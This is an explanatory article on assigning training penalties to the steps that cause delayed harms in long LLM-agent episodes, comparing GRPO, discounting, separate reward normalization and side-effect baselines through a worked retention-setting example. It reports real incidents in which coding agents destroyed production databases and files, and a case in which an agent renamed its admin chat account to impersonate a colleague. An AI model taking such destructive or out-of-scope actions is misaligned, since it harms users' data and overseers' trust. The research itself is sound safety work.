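# Attributing delayed harms to their causal steps in long language-model agent episodes

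## How agents are trained with penalties, and why some harms appear late

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by sending commands to other software and reading the results. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a check at the end scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent that has done damage can receive a negative score, or penalty. The damage may appear long after the action that set it up. For example, an agent may alter a configuration file early in a task and much later run a routine script that destroys data because of the alteration. The developers then have to decide which of the agent's actions to penalize.

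### Agents, steps and episodes

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, define an agentic system as one that has persistent objectives and can perceive an environment, plan over several steps and act on outside systems through tools. A tool is any outside function that the model can invoke, such as a command line, a web browser or a database client. The model invokes a tool by writing a tool call, which is text that names the tool and supplies its arguments. A surrounding program, the harness, executes the call. The harness also builds the text that the model reads, tracks state and schedules checks, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

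A step is one model response with its tool call, plus the result the tool returns. An episode is one complete run of the agent on a task, from the first instruction to the end. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of training methods, gives a range of 10 to more than 100 steps per episode and mentions one software-repair setup that averaged about 64 steps and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes).

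The agent sees only part of its environment. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a text adventure, in which the agent types "go south" and reads that it is in front of a garden. That sentence is an observation, and it leaves out most of the state, which is the whole game world. This kind of setting is called a partially observable Markov decision process. When an agent works on a server, the state includes every file, setting and account on the machine, but the agent observes only what its commands print.

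An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In the training methods covered by *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), the language model is the policy. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine the probability of each response given the text so far.

### Rewards, penalties and the policy gradient

A reward is the number that the environment or a checking program assigns to behaviour, often only once per episode. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a framework for training agents on long tasks, the environment returns a single reward between 0 and 1 after the last step, based on how far the agent completed the task. A penalty for harm works the same way but uses a different check, such as whether the customer records still exist. The two checks can give conflicting results. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes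 Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) points out that an agent can do irreversible damage on its way to a passing result, and that the final score shows neither the damage nor where the run first went wrong.

Training then has to turn the number into a change of the model's weights. The standard tool is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\right]$$

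Here $J$ is the average reward the policy earns, $\theta$ is the weights, $T$ is the number of steps, $a_t$ is the model's response at step $t$, and $h_t$ is the text in the model's context at that step. Moving the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ makes this response more likely. The advantage, $A_t$, sets the sign and size of the move, so a positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The formula adds up these moves over the steps of an episode, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the sums over many episodes. A response consists of many tokens and its log-probability is the sum of theirs, so the advantage of a step acts on the whole response, not only on the few characters that turned out to matter.

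The advantage compares an action with what the policy would have achieved on average from the same state:

$$A_t = Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)$$

$V(s)$ is the average final reward of episodes that continue from state $s$ under the current policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the average when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. Suppose the average final reward from some state is −0.3, but falls to −0.8 if the agent issues a certain delete command there. The advantage of the command is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ = −0.8 − (−0.3) = −0.5, and training should make it rarer. An action that doesn't change the expected reward has an advantage of zero, and one that reduces the danger has a positive advantage, even if the episode later ends in disaster.

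Nobody knows $Q$ and $V$ exactly for a real agent, so every training method works with estimates. The crudest, which Zhang describes as REINFORCE, uses the reward of the whole episode in place of $A_t$ at every step. The widely used method GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) also gives all steps of an episode one common score. Credit assignment tries to improve on this by deciding how much of an episode's reward or penalty each step should receive. Zhang gives the example of a wrong tool call at the third step of a long episode. Under a common score, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

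Occasionally, none of the agent's steps produced the result. Wang and colleagues found that in 25 of 58 failed runs in one public collection, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. These runs failed to complete a task and harmed no one, but a penalty for damage could similarly be assigned to a step that didn't cause it.

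### Why harm and cause come apart

A delayed harm is damage that appears in the environment some steps after the action that made it likely. That earlier action is the initiating step, and the later action during which the damage takes place is the executing step. In agent work, the connection between them is usually a piece of state that persists beyond the step in which the agent changed it.

Files are the most common route for delayed harm. *Quine* (2026), a design for running agents as ordinary operating-system processes, sorts an agent's state by how long it lasts. Process memory disappears when the process ends, child processes inherit environment variables as copies, and the file system persists and is open to every other process with permission to read it. An edit to a shared file can therefore affect programs that have no other contact with the agent, long after the edit has dropped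 out of the text the model is reading.

Scheduled jobs can also delay harm. Coder's *Conversation Data Retention*, the documentation of a platform for coding agents, describes a background process that runs about every ten minutes and deletes archived conversations and their messages once they exceed a retention period. If an agent sets that period too short, the process can delete data that should have been kept without any further action by the agent. The deletion can happen between two steps or after the last one, so the transcript contains an initiating step for the harm but no executing step.

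Changed permissions and identities persist in much the same way. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent transcripts for safety evaluation, contains artificial cases in two parts. In the first part, the agent acquires reusable state, such as a permission, and in the second, a risky action depends on it. A case ends unsafely if the agent acts on the inherited permission, and safely if the agent refuses to use it, verifies it or otherwise neutralizes it. The decisive choice therefore comes at the later step, although the danger dates from the earlier one.

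Wang and colleagues describe a less artificial example from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. It never restored the account name. Only two of the agent's 98 actions in that run, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

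Stored memory can extend the delay between a step and the harm it causes beyond a single task. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, includes coding agents that save project conventions and earlier fixes and consult them in later edits. A false note saved on Monday can affect an edit made on Friday in a different episode. *JANUS* (2026), a framework for training safety monitors, addresses the same problem of early signals that may turn into harm only after many steps. A monitor that judges the behaviour already in the transcript can therefore give its warning too late.

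The typical interval between a causal step and the resulting harm remains unclear. The closest measurement concerns task failure. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, 88 of them from a collection in which teams of agents answer research questions. In those 88 runs, the fault that led to the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median distance from there to the visible symptom was 67% of the run. Measured in steps, the median distance was 5.5 and the longest was 126. These figures are limited as evidence about damage for two reasons. The annotation protocol places the symptom where the wrong answer is given as final or the run ends, so symptoms tend to fall late by definition. Also, none of the runs changed a shared or third-party system, so there was no outside damage whose timing could be measured. The figures support the claim that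 mistakes enter early and stay uncorrected, but they can't be used to estimate how often harms are delayed.

### A documented case

In at least one well-documented incident, an agent's earlier change led it to destroy data later. On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs a platform for online courses, was using the coding agent Claude Code to deploy a website with Terraform. Terraform creates and deletes cloud infrastructure, and records the resources it controls in a state file. Grigorev (2026) describes what happened next in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

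The state file was on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create everything again. Grigorev interrupted the process and told the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive of the old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. Nothing broke immediately, and Grigorev did not notice. Later the agent said it would finish with `terraform destroy` because this was cleaner than deleting resources one by one. Grigorev thought the command would delete only the duplicates, as it would have with the newer state file. Instead, it deleted the production database, the network, the load balancers and the automatic backups. The cloud provider found a remaining snapshot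 and restored it after 24 hours.

In the terms used here, unpacking the archive was the initiating step and `terraform destroy` the executing step. Accounts of the cause differ. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, which precedes both steps. Grigorev blames himself for delegating the commands, and reports that the agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate. Nobody assigned a penalty, because this happened in ordinary use and not in training. Training can change only the agent's part in such a sequence of events, and it needs a rule for choosing between the two steps, which is the purpose of the competing definitions of a causal step.

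In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Jacobs reports that a coding agent at the software firm PocketOS deleted a production database and its backups in April 2026 with a single call to the cloud provider. The same step initiated and executed the harm, so it would be clear which step to penalize. The initiating step is harder to identify in another case. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent that cleaned out a test folder and deleted 48,218 live files because the folder contained links to the user's working directories. It is unknown whether an agent had created those links, and the story rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

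### The retention-setting example

The following example is constructed to keep the arithmetic simple. An agent performs maintenance on a company's servers in an episode of 40 steps. At step 6 it changes the retention setting, the number of days the system keeps records, from 30 to 0. At step 31 it runs a cleanup script that deletes every record older than the setting allows. Under the old setting the script would delete only what the company wants removed, but at 0 every record counts as expired, so the script deletes customer records. A final check finds them missing and gives the episode a penalty of −1. The episode would have received 0 if the records had survived. Completing the maintenance task earns no reward, so the score measures only harm. Step 6 is the initiating step, step 31 is the executing step, and the other 38 steps do not contribute to the data loss.

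The mechanism is realistic. Coder's default retention period is 30 days, and Claude Code also keeps its own session logs for 30 days by default. Willison (2025) points out that one line in a settings file controls when Claude Code deletes those logs, and that setting it to 99999 days delays deletion for 274 years. Changing that line to a number below 30 would shorten the period.

The developers sample eight training episodes of the same task from the same policy. Three contain the edit. In two of these, the cleanup runs and the records are lost. The third ends before the cleanup, so the records are still there when the check runs, even though the setting is still 0. In four of the five episodes without the edit, the cleanup runs and no records are lost.

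| Number of episodes | Setting changed to 0 | Cleanup runs | Customer records | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes | lost | −1 |
| 1 | yes | no | intact | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | intact | 0 |
| 1 | no | no | intact | 0 |

The example assumes that the policy's true probabilities are known, so that its answers can be exact. The agent makes the edit with probability 3/8 and runs the cleanup with probability 3/4, independently of whether it made the edit. The true probability that an episode ends in harm is then 3/8 × 3/4 = 9/32, or about 0.28, compared with 2/8 = 0.25 in the sample. The cleanup ran in two of the three episodes with the edit and in four of the five without it, but because the example assumes independence, that difference is due to chance. Real developers would have only the eight transcripts, two of them marked −1, and a cleanup script that ran in six episodes and did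 damage in two.

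## What goes wrong when every step shares the penalty

The simplest way to assign the two penalties is uniform spreading, which treats every step the same. GRPO does this by design. It scores each episode by comparing it with others sampled for the same task, then gives that score to every step.

### GRPO on the eight episodes

For a group of $G$ episodes with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the advantage of episode $i$ is

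$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation. In the retention-setting example the mean is −2/8 = −0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A harmed episode therefore gets (−1 + 0.25)/0.433 = −1.732, and a safe one gets 0.25/0.433 = +0.577. All 40 steps of a harmed episode receive −1.732, including the 38 that had nothing to do with the data loss.

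Adding up the scores of the episodes that contain an action gives only a rough idea of how the update treats it, because the same command occurs in slightly different contexts.

| Action | Harmed episodes with it | Safe episodes with it | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting changed to 0 | 2 | 1 | −2.887 |
| Cleanup script | 2 | 4 | −1.155 |
| Any action in all eight episodes | 2 | 6 | 0 |
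| Irrelevant command in the same three episodes as the edit | 2 | 1 | −2.887 |

Comparing whole episodes already assigns some credit. The effects of an action that occurs in every episode cancel out, and the edit gets a stronger penalty than the cleanup. But suppose the agent also listed a log directory in the three episodes with the edit. The listing would get the same penalty as the edit, and there would be no way to tell them apart from the eight rewards.

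Such coincidences are common in small groups. A harmless command that the agent issues with probability 3/8, independently of everything else, appears in both harmed episodes 14% of the time, and its sum is then almost always negative. If the agent has 20 such commands, the chance that at least one gets blamed this way is about 95%.

The cleanup's −1.155 reflects a real effect, since the script does destroy records when it runs after the edit. The model reads the earlier steps before it acts, so enough training could make the cleanup rarer only in episodes where the edit has been made. But a single update from eight episodes may also make it rarer on servers where the setting is normal.

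Undeserved credit arises in the same way. The third episode with the edit ended before the cleanup, so its +0.577 makes the edit more likely. *TACO* (Feng, Wu et al., 2026) describes the same problem in models that write code to crop and zoom images. If every token shares the final answer's score, training rewards redundant code when the answer is right and penalizes correct reasoning when a later tool call spoils the answer.

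### Bias, noise and the number of steps

If the developers use the plain episode reward minus an average, these errors cancel over many episodes. At any point in an episode, the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=0$$

When the choice at a step doesn't affect the reward, every action there gets the same average reward, so the updates for the different actions cancel on average. Only steps where the choice matters contribute to the average update. The gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many samples is the true gradient. GRPO's group mean includes the episode's own reward, which multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G (7/8 here) but doesn't change its direction.

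An irrelevant command's scores cancel out only over many episodes. GRPO's scores have a variance of 1 within a group, so the command's average score over $n$ episodes typically lies about $1/\sqrt{n}$ from zero, which is 0.58 after three episodes and 0.058 after 300. The edit's average settles near −1.04 instead, because three quarters of the episodes with the edit end in harm. In the table, the command and the edit both average −0.96, but after 300 episodes the developers could easily tell them apart.

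This calculation covers one action at a time. In a real model, all steps share the same weights, so every step adds its own noise to the same update. Pernot and Retault (2026) work out the consequences in *Drowning in Routine*. They call a state routine if the agent's choice there doesn't change the distribution of the final reward, and critical if it does. The decision density $\rho$ is the expected number of critical steps divided by the total number of steps $T$. They prove that routine steps contribute nothing to the average GRPO update, even after division by the standard deviation.

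Routine steps do contribute noise. Write $u_t$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$, restricted to one weight of the model. GRPO's update from one episode is $\hat{A}\sum_t u_t$. If the $u_t$ of the routine steps are roughly uncorrelated and each has variance $v$, then $T_R$ routine steps add

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big[\hat{A}\sum_{t\ \text{routine}}u_t\Big]\approx \mathbb{E}[\hat{A}^2]\;T_R\;v$$

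The variance grows in proportion to the number of routine steps, so the standard deviation of the noise grows with the square root of that number. The signal comes only from the critical steps, so it stays the same. A method that used the exact advantage of each step would multiply every routine $u_t$ by zero and add no noise. Its signal-to-noise ratio would therefore be better than GRPO's by a factor of order $\rho^{-1/2}$. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) also derives a variance that grows about linearly with episode length, under similar assumptions.

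Zhang claims that with 100 turns and a yes-or-no reward, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse than in a task with one turn. Pernot and Retault's formula gives a factor of √100 = 10 when one step in 100 is critical. The difference is partly a matter of definition, because *h1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason over longer problems, defines the ratio as the squared mean divided by the variance, which makes the factor 100. Averaging over $N$ episodes reduces the noise by a factor of only $\sqrt{N}$, so under either definition developers need about 100 times as many episodes to compensate. Zhang's figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many times more episodes are needed, but it is ten times too high for an ordinary signal-to-noise ratio.

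It also assumes that only one step matters. If 50 of the 100 steps are critical, the factor is √2, or about 1.4. Later in the same survey, Zhang says more carefully that the variance doesn't follow any universal multiplier based on length alone.

In the retention-setting example, step 6 is always critical, and step 31 is critical only after the edit, which happens in 3/8 of the episodes. An episode therefore has an average of 1.375 critical steps out of 40. This gives a factor of about √(40/1.375) = 5.4, or about 29 times as many episodes, ignoring the constants that the scaling law leaves open.

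Pernot and Retault tested the law in an artificial environment where they could set the decision density, and it explained 99.9% of the variation in the measured ratio over a fifty-fold range. However, they built the environment to satisfy the law's assumptions, and its reward represented task success rather than harm. For real agents the law is closer to an upper limit, because a model that writes its routine commands with near certainty has very small $u_t$ at those steps, so they add little noise. The comparison also assumes that the advantages are known exactly, which is never true in practice.

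The noise also varies across actions. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) points out that rare actions can produce disproportionately large gradients, so an unusual but harmless command in a penalized episode can strongly affect the update. *SocialRL* (2026) compares GRPO with a method that estimates the value of each turn. It finds that GRPO's extra variance accumulates as conversations get longer, but that the relative gap between the methods can grow, stay constant or shrink.

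### The echo trap and groups without contrast

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a training failure that later papers often connect with uniform spreading. They trained small language models on a gambling task, two grid puzzles and a simulated web shop, with at most five turns per episode. On the gambling task and the grid puzzles, performance often improved at first and then collapsed. In the gambling task, the models' reasoning went from varied to a few fixed phrases as training continued, a pattern the researchers named the echo trap. In one run, the variation in reward between episodes of the same task fell sharply at update 40, and the average reward collapsed at update 90.

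Zhang cites the echo trap as evidence that a score for the whole episode is too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones. The experiments, none of which involved harm, don't isolate that cause. Training also collapsed with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which uses a second model, called a critic, to estimate a separate advantage for each token. Training collapsed on the gambling task too, where each episode has a single turn and there is no credit to divide between steps. PPO stayed stable for longer than GRPO on that task and on one of the grid puzzles, but GRPO was more stable on the other puzzle, whose random transitions make the value of a state hard to estimate.

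*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a partly overlapping team, offers a different explanation that applies more directly to penalties for harm. The team sorted training tasks by how much the reward varied between episodes of the same task. When the reward varied little, it contributed little to the update. Regularization, the extra terms that keep the model close to its starting point and keep its output varied, contributed equally for every task. Updates from tasks with little reward variation therefore had almost nothing to do with the task.

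Harm is often rare, so many groups contain no harmful episode. All rewards in such a group are equal, and every advantage is zero. With the example's harm probability of 9/32, this happens in 7% of groups of eight. If the probability were 1%, it would happen in 92% of them. To address this, the follow-up trains only on the tasks whose rewards vary most, which improved task success in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. If the reward measured only harm, the same filter would select tasks in which the agent causes harm in some episodes but not others.

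### Distortions that more episodes don't remove

Practical training adds steps to the plain policy gradient, and some of them change the direction of the average update, not just its noise.

GRPO's original objective averages over the tokens of each episode before averaging over episodes. If all steps are about equally long, each step of a harmed 40-step episode carries −1.732/40 = −0.043, and each step of a harmed 10-step episode carries −0.173. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this as a bias, and *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the resulting incentive for the model to dilute a penalty by producing a longer wrong answer. An agent could do the same by continuing to work after the damage.

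The bias also reduces the net penalty on the edit. Suppose the one safe episode with the edit ended after 10 steps, while the two harmed episodes ran for 40. The edit then gets 2 × (−0.043) + 0.058 = −0.029. If all three had run for 40 steps, it would have got −0.072, so dividing by length reduces the net penalty by 60%.

The size of the effect in practice is disputed. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it matters little in plain GRPO, because the contributions of good and bad responses roughly balance. That balance seems less likely with delayed harms. A harm that needs 25 steps to appear can't appear in a 10-step episode, so harmed episodes will tend to be longer. A simple remedy is to divide by the total number of tokens in the group, as DAPO does (*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, 2026), so that every token has the same weight.

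Dividing by the standard deviation also strengthens the penalty for rare harms, which developers may or may not want. If one episode in a group of eight ends in harm, its advantage is −2.65, but if four do, each gets −1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this effect a difficulty bias because the division changes how much each task counts in training.

Discounting is an older technique that reduces the influence of a reward on steps far before it. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, give the usual formula:

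$$R_t^{\text{base}}=\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,r_{t'}$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The discount doesn't distinguish steps by what they contributed. With $\gamma$ = 0.95 and a penalty of −1 at step 40, the edit at step 6 receives −0.17 and the cleanup at step 31 receives −0.63. The cleanup's penalty is thus 3.6 times the edit's, although the edit raised the chance of harm by more (from 28% to 75%, compared with 75% to 100% for the cleanup). Step 40 receives the largest penalty, nine steps after the records were gone. Discounting makes sense when causes tend to be close to their effects, which isn't the case for delayed harms.

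Methods that give rewards at many steps have a related problem. *A²TGPO* (2026) observes that a discounted sum has more terms for early turns than for late ones, so its size depends on the turn's position. It divides each sum by the square root of the number of terms to keep the scores comparable across turns.

### When the task reward hides the penalty

The example has no reward for completing the task, but real training usually includes one. Suppose the maintenance job requires the cleanup, completing the job earns 5 points, and data loss still subtracts 1 point. The usual approach is to add the reward and the penalty, then apply the GRPO formula to the total. The alternative is to normalize each one within the group, then add the results.

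| Episodes | Task reward | Penalty | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, rewards normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with edit and cleanup, records lost | 5 | −1 | +0.24 | −1.15 |
| 4 with cleanup only, records intact | 5 | 0 | +0.73 | +1.15 |
| 2 without cleanup, records intact | 0 | 0 | −1.70 | −1.15 |

When the developers add the rewards first, the episodes that destroyed customer data get a positive advantage, and training makes all their steps more likely, including the edit. The task reward dominates the sum because it varies much more than the penalty. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning sheet music into programs, warns of this effect in general terms. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that adding rewards first also loses information, because different combinations with the same total become indistinguishable.

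Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduced separate normalization in *GDPO*. In their simplest example, two episodes can each earn two yes-or-no rewards. If one episode earns neither, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earned one reward or both, while GDPO doubles the advantage when it earned both. GDPO also rescales the sums across the training batch. The table omits this step because it doesn't change their order. In tests on tool calling, mathematics and coding, GDPO did better than GRPO on both correctness and secondary goals such as format and length, though none of the secondary goals concerned a harm. On the tool-calling task, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation matched GDPO's gain in correctness but never learned the format.

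The last column of the table also shows a limit of the method. Losing the records and failing to run the cleanup both get −1.15, because each happened in two of the eight episodes and normalization removes the difference in their original sizes. The developers have to restore that difference with weights. Doubling the penalty's weight, for example, gives −2.89 to the episodes that lost records and −0.58 to those that didn't run the cleanup.

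Two later papers criticize separate normalization on similar grounds. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training agents to converse with people in care, notes that an episode with a goal score of 8 and a safety violation can still rank above a safe episode with a score of 5. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that the method still weights the rewards implicitly, and that conflicting goals can pull the update in opposite directions. Separate normalization keeps the penalty visible in the episode's score, but all 40 steps still receive that same score.

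### How much undeserved credit successful episodes contain

Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ProAS*, measured how often uniform spreading rewards useless actions. They trained agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and on WebShop, the simulated shop from the echo-trap experiments. They built a reference graph of valid moves from known solutions and called any action outside it unreasonable. In the successful episodes of a small model trained with GRPO, 41.6% of the actions in ALFWorld and 39.6% in WebShop were unreasonable. These actions received the same positive advantage as the useful ones. The percentages depend on the graph, since an unusual but valid action counts as unreasonable until a successful episode adds it to the graph.

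Unreasonable actions in a model's history can lower its chance of success even when they don't change the environment. The researchers took one ALFWorld episode, fixed the state of the environment and sampled 50 continuations. With the original history in the model's context, 82% succeeded, compared with 58% when four unreasonable steps were inserted into the history and the environment was left unchanged.

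In another test, Ding and colleagues looked for the actions that deserve the most blame in a failed episode. At each of four points, they kept the episode up to that point, forbade the agent's original action and sampled 50 continuations. From the earliest point to the latest, 24%, 16%, 10% and 0% of the continuations succeeded. Counting the forbidden action, the original episode had 47, 23, 11 and 4 actions from these points onward that failed to advance the task. They call this count Future-Drift and conclude that actions with a higher count should receive a heavier penalty.

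The test covers a single episode, and the difference between 24% and 16% is 12 successes versus 8, which could easily be chance. An earlier starting point also leaves more time to recover, so position alone might produce the same pattern. A training comparison suggests that Future-Drift adds something beyond position, since replacing it with the number of remaining steps lowered success by 5.5 percentage points in ALFWorld and 1.6 in WebShop.

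The full method sets the advantage of unreasonable actions to zero in successful episodes and distributes the penalty in failed episodes by Future-Drift, which counts the remaining unproductive steps. It raised the small model's task success rate from 70.3% to 87.0% in ALFWorld and from 57.0% to 64.6% in WebShop, but its penalty rule would not transfer well to delayed harm. Future-Drift can never rise from one step to the next, so step 1 would always get at least as much blame as the edit at step 6. If the graph classed all 40 steps as progress on the maintenance job, Future-Drift would be zero at every step and there would be no penalty.

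### The case for uniform spreading

Uniform spreading needs only the final rewards, so developers don't have to restore earlier states, label steps or train another model. Pernot and Retault note that a learned critic doubles the models' memory use and is hard to train accurately at this scale. In their analysis, a critic helps only when the variance of its errors is below the decision density, which is a strict condition when one step in 40 matters. When many steps matter, GRPO can perform as well without a critic as methods that use one.

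The published comparisons all show that step-by-step estimates are not automatically better. In Ding and colleagues' experiments with the small model, PPO scored 73.2% in ALFWorld, compared with 70.3% for GRPO, but in WebShop it scored 55.2%, compared with 57.0% for GRPO. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

Wrong attribution can do much more damage than none. When Ding and colleagues replaced the labels from their graph with random ones, success in ALFWorld fell to about 48%, some 22 points below plain GRPO. In WebShop it fell to 49.2%, about 8 points below. A method that concentrates the signal on a few steps also concentrates its attribution errors. The measure here is again task success, but the mechanism is not specific to it.

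The blame that GRPO puts on an irrelevant command averages out over enough episodes, because the command isn't connected with the harm. But more data doesn't correct a method that consistently picks the wrong step, because it makes the same error in every batch. If the developers always put the whole penalty on the cleanup, the agent would learn to skip a routine job and would still set the retention period to 0 in three episodes out of eight.

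## Defining the harm, its time window and its causal step

Before developers can trace a delayed harm to a step, they have to decide what counts as harm, how long to watch for it, what "caused" means, and what to compare the agent's action with. In the retention-setting example, these choices determine whether the edit at step 6 or the cleanup at step 31 gets the larger penalty. They also determine whether the episode that included the edit but ended before the cleanup gets any penalty.

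### What counts as harm

Some researchers have tried to define damage in general terms, so that nobody has to list everything an agent must leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $d$ measures how far the state of the environment differs from a baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

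The obvious baseline is the starting state, but it also penalizes the agent for changes that others make. In a toy sushi restaurant, this gave the agent a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. Another baseline is the state the environment would have reached if the agent had never acted. It removes the reason to interfere, but it can make the agent undo its own work. An agent that earned a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt put the vase back afterwards, because the vase breaks in the baseline. The stepwise inaction baseline, adapted from work by Turner and others, avoids this problem by leaving out only the agent's latest action.

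In the retention example, a general measure of change would count even a proper cleanup as damage under either baseline. With the correct setting, the cleanup still deletes records more than 30 days old, which exist in the starting state and would still exist if the agent had done nothing. A check for missing records less than 30 days old works better, but it catches only a harm that the developers anticipated.

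### How long to watch

The third edited episode ended before the cleanup, so GRPO gave the edit a positive advantage of 0.577. But the retention setting was still 0, and the next cleanup would delete the records. The developers can catch this by keeping the sandbox running after the agent stops and checking the records later.

Suppose a scheduled job runs the same cleanup every night, so the records are gone by the next morning in all three edited episodes. The group's mean reward is then −0.375, each harmed episode gets an advantage of −1.29, and the edit's advantages add up to −3.87 instead of −2.89. The agent's own cleanup no longer affects the outcome, so its total advantage of +0.52 is due to chance.

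Running the environment forward without the agent is an idea from the side-effects literature. Krakovna and colleagues noticed that the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it also breaks in the baseline. They therefore use inaction rollouts, which run a model of the environment forward with the agent doing nothing. One rollout starts from the state after the action and the other from the state without it, and the vase breaks only in the first rollout.

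Turner and others compare the two rollouts at a single later time, which misses anything that happens after that time. Krakovna and colleagues instead add up the differences at all later steps $k$, with weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. A lasting effect that begins $k$ steps after the action then counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one, or 37% as much when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $k = 100$.

For agents on servers, the window needs to be as long as the slowest process that could turn a change into damage. An agent that disables the renewal of a security certificate may cause no trouble for months. Moving the sandbox's clock forward or starting scheduled jobs by hand could shorten the wait. A longer window also includes more events unrelated to the agent, so the developers should run a second copy of the sandbox without the agent for comparison.

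If only agents start the cleanup, leaving the sandbox idle will never reveal the danger. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reward the agent for leaving the environment in a state where it could still complete other tasks, and they don't reset the environment between tasks. Similarly, developers could start another maintenance task in the used sandbox and then check the records. Krakovna and colleagues measured side effects directly, but only in small grid puzzles. In three of the puzzles, an agent without the extra reward caused an average of one, one and two side effects per episode, an agent given the exact reward caused none, and an agent given a neural network's approximation of the reward caused 0.12, 0.22 and 0.53.

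The same paper shows that inaction rollouts can fail to encourage repairs. In its example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. Similarly, an agent that set the retention period to 0 and noticed the mistake at step 20 would have no incentive to restore the original value. Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode, when the door is still closed and the vase is intact.

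Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that an inaction rollout is a poor model of what the agent would do next. For example, an agent that has just jumped can't prepare to land in such a rollout. They suggest letting the agent continue under its current policy instead.

The objection matters a great deal in the retention example because, if no scheduled job exists, an inaction rollout from step 6 never reaches the cleanup and the edit looks harmless. Inaction rollouts can also exaggerate harm. If an agent stops a database to back it up, the rollout never restarts it, so the agent appears to cause a permanent outage. Continuations under the agent's policy therefore give a better estimate of the consequences of steps within an episode. After the last step the agent has stopped, so an idle environment is a reasonable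 model again.

Delay causes a different problem when the penalty's weight changes over time. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (Hiremath, 2026) considers safety methods whose penalty decays whenever no harm signal arrives. After the penalty decays, the same stimulus can cause the same harm again. Under this rule, the penalty would also decay before a delayed harm appeared.

Hiremath's remedy is to change the environment so that the platform keeps a lasting record of where harm occurred and makes the system less likely to return there. In simulated cascades on networks of 250 nodes, the system kept 82% of its task reward, and a repeated stimulus reached a peak 33% as large as the first time, compared with 98% in a control whose policy observed the same record but whose environment did not change. These experiments used cascade size as a stand-in for harm and involved no language models. On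 a company's server, a comparable measure might be to block retention periods of 0, which would protect the records without making the agent any less likely to attempt the edit.

### Which step counts as the cause

At least four steps could count as the cause of a delayed harm, depending on how the cause is defined. The table applies each definition to the original example and to a variant in which the agent makes the edit but leaves the cleanup to the nightly job.

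| Definition of the causal step | Agent runs the cleanup | Nightly job runs the cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Executing step | 31 | none |
| Initiating step | 6 | 6 |
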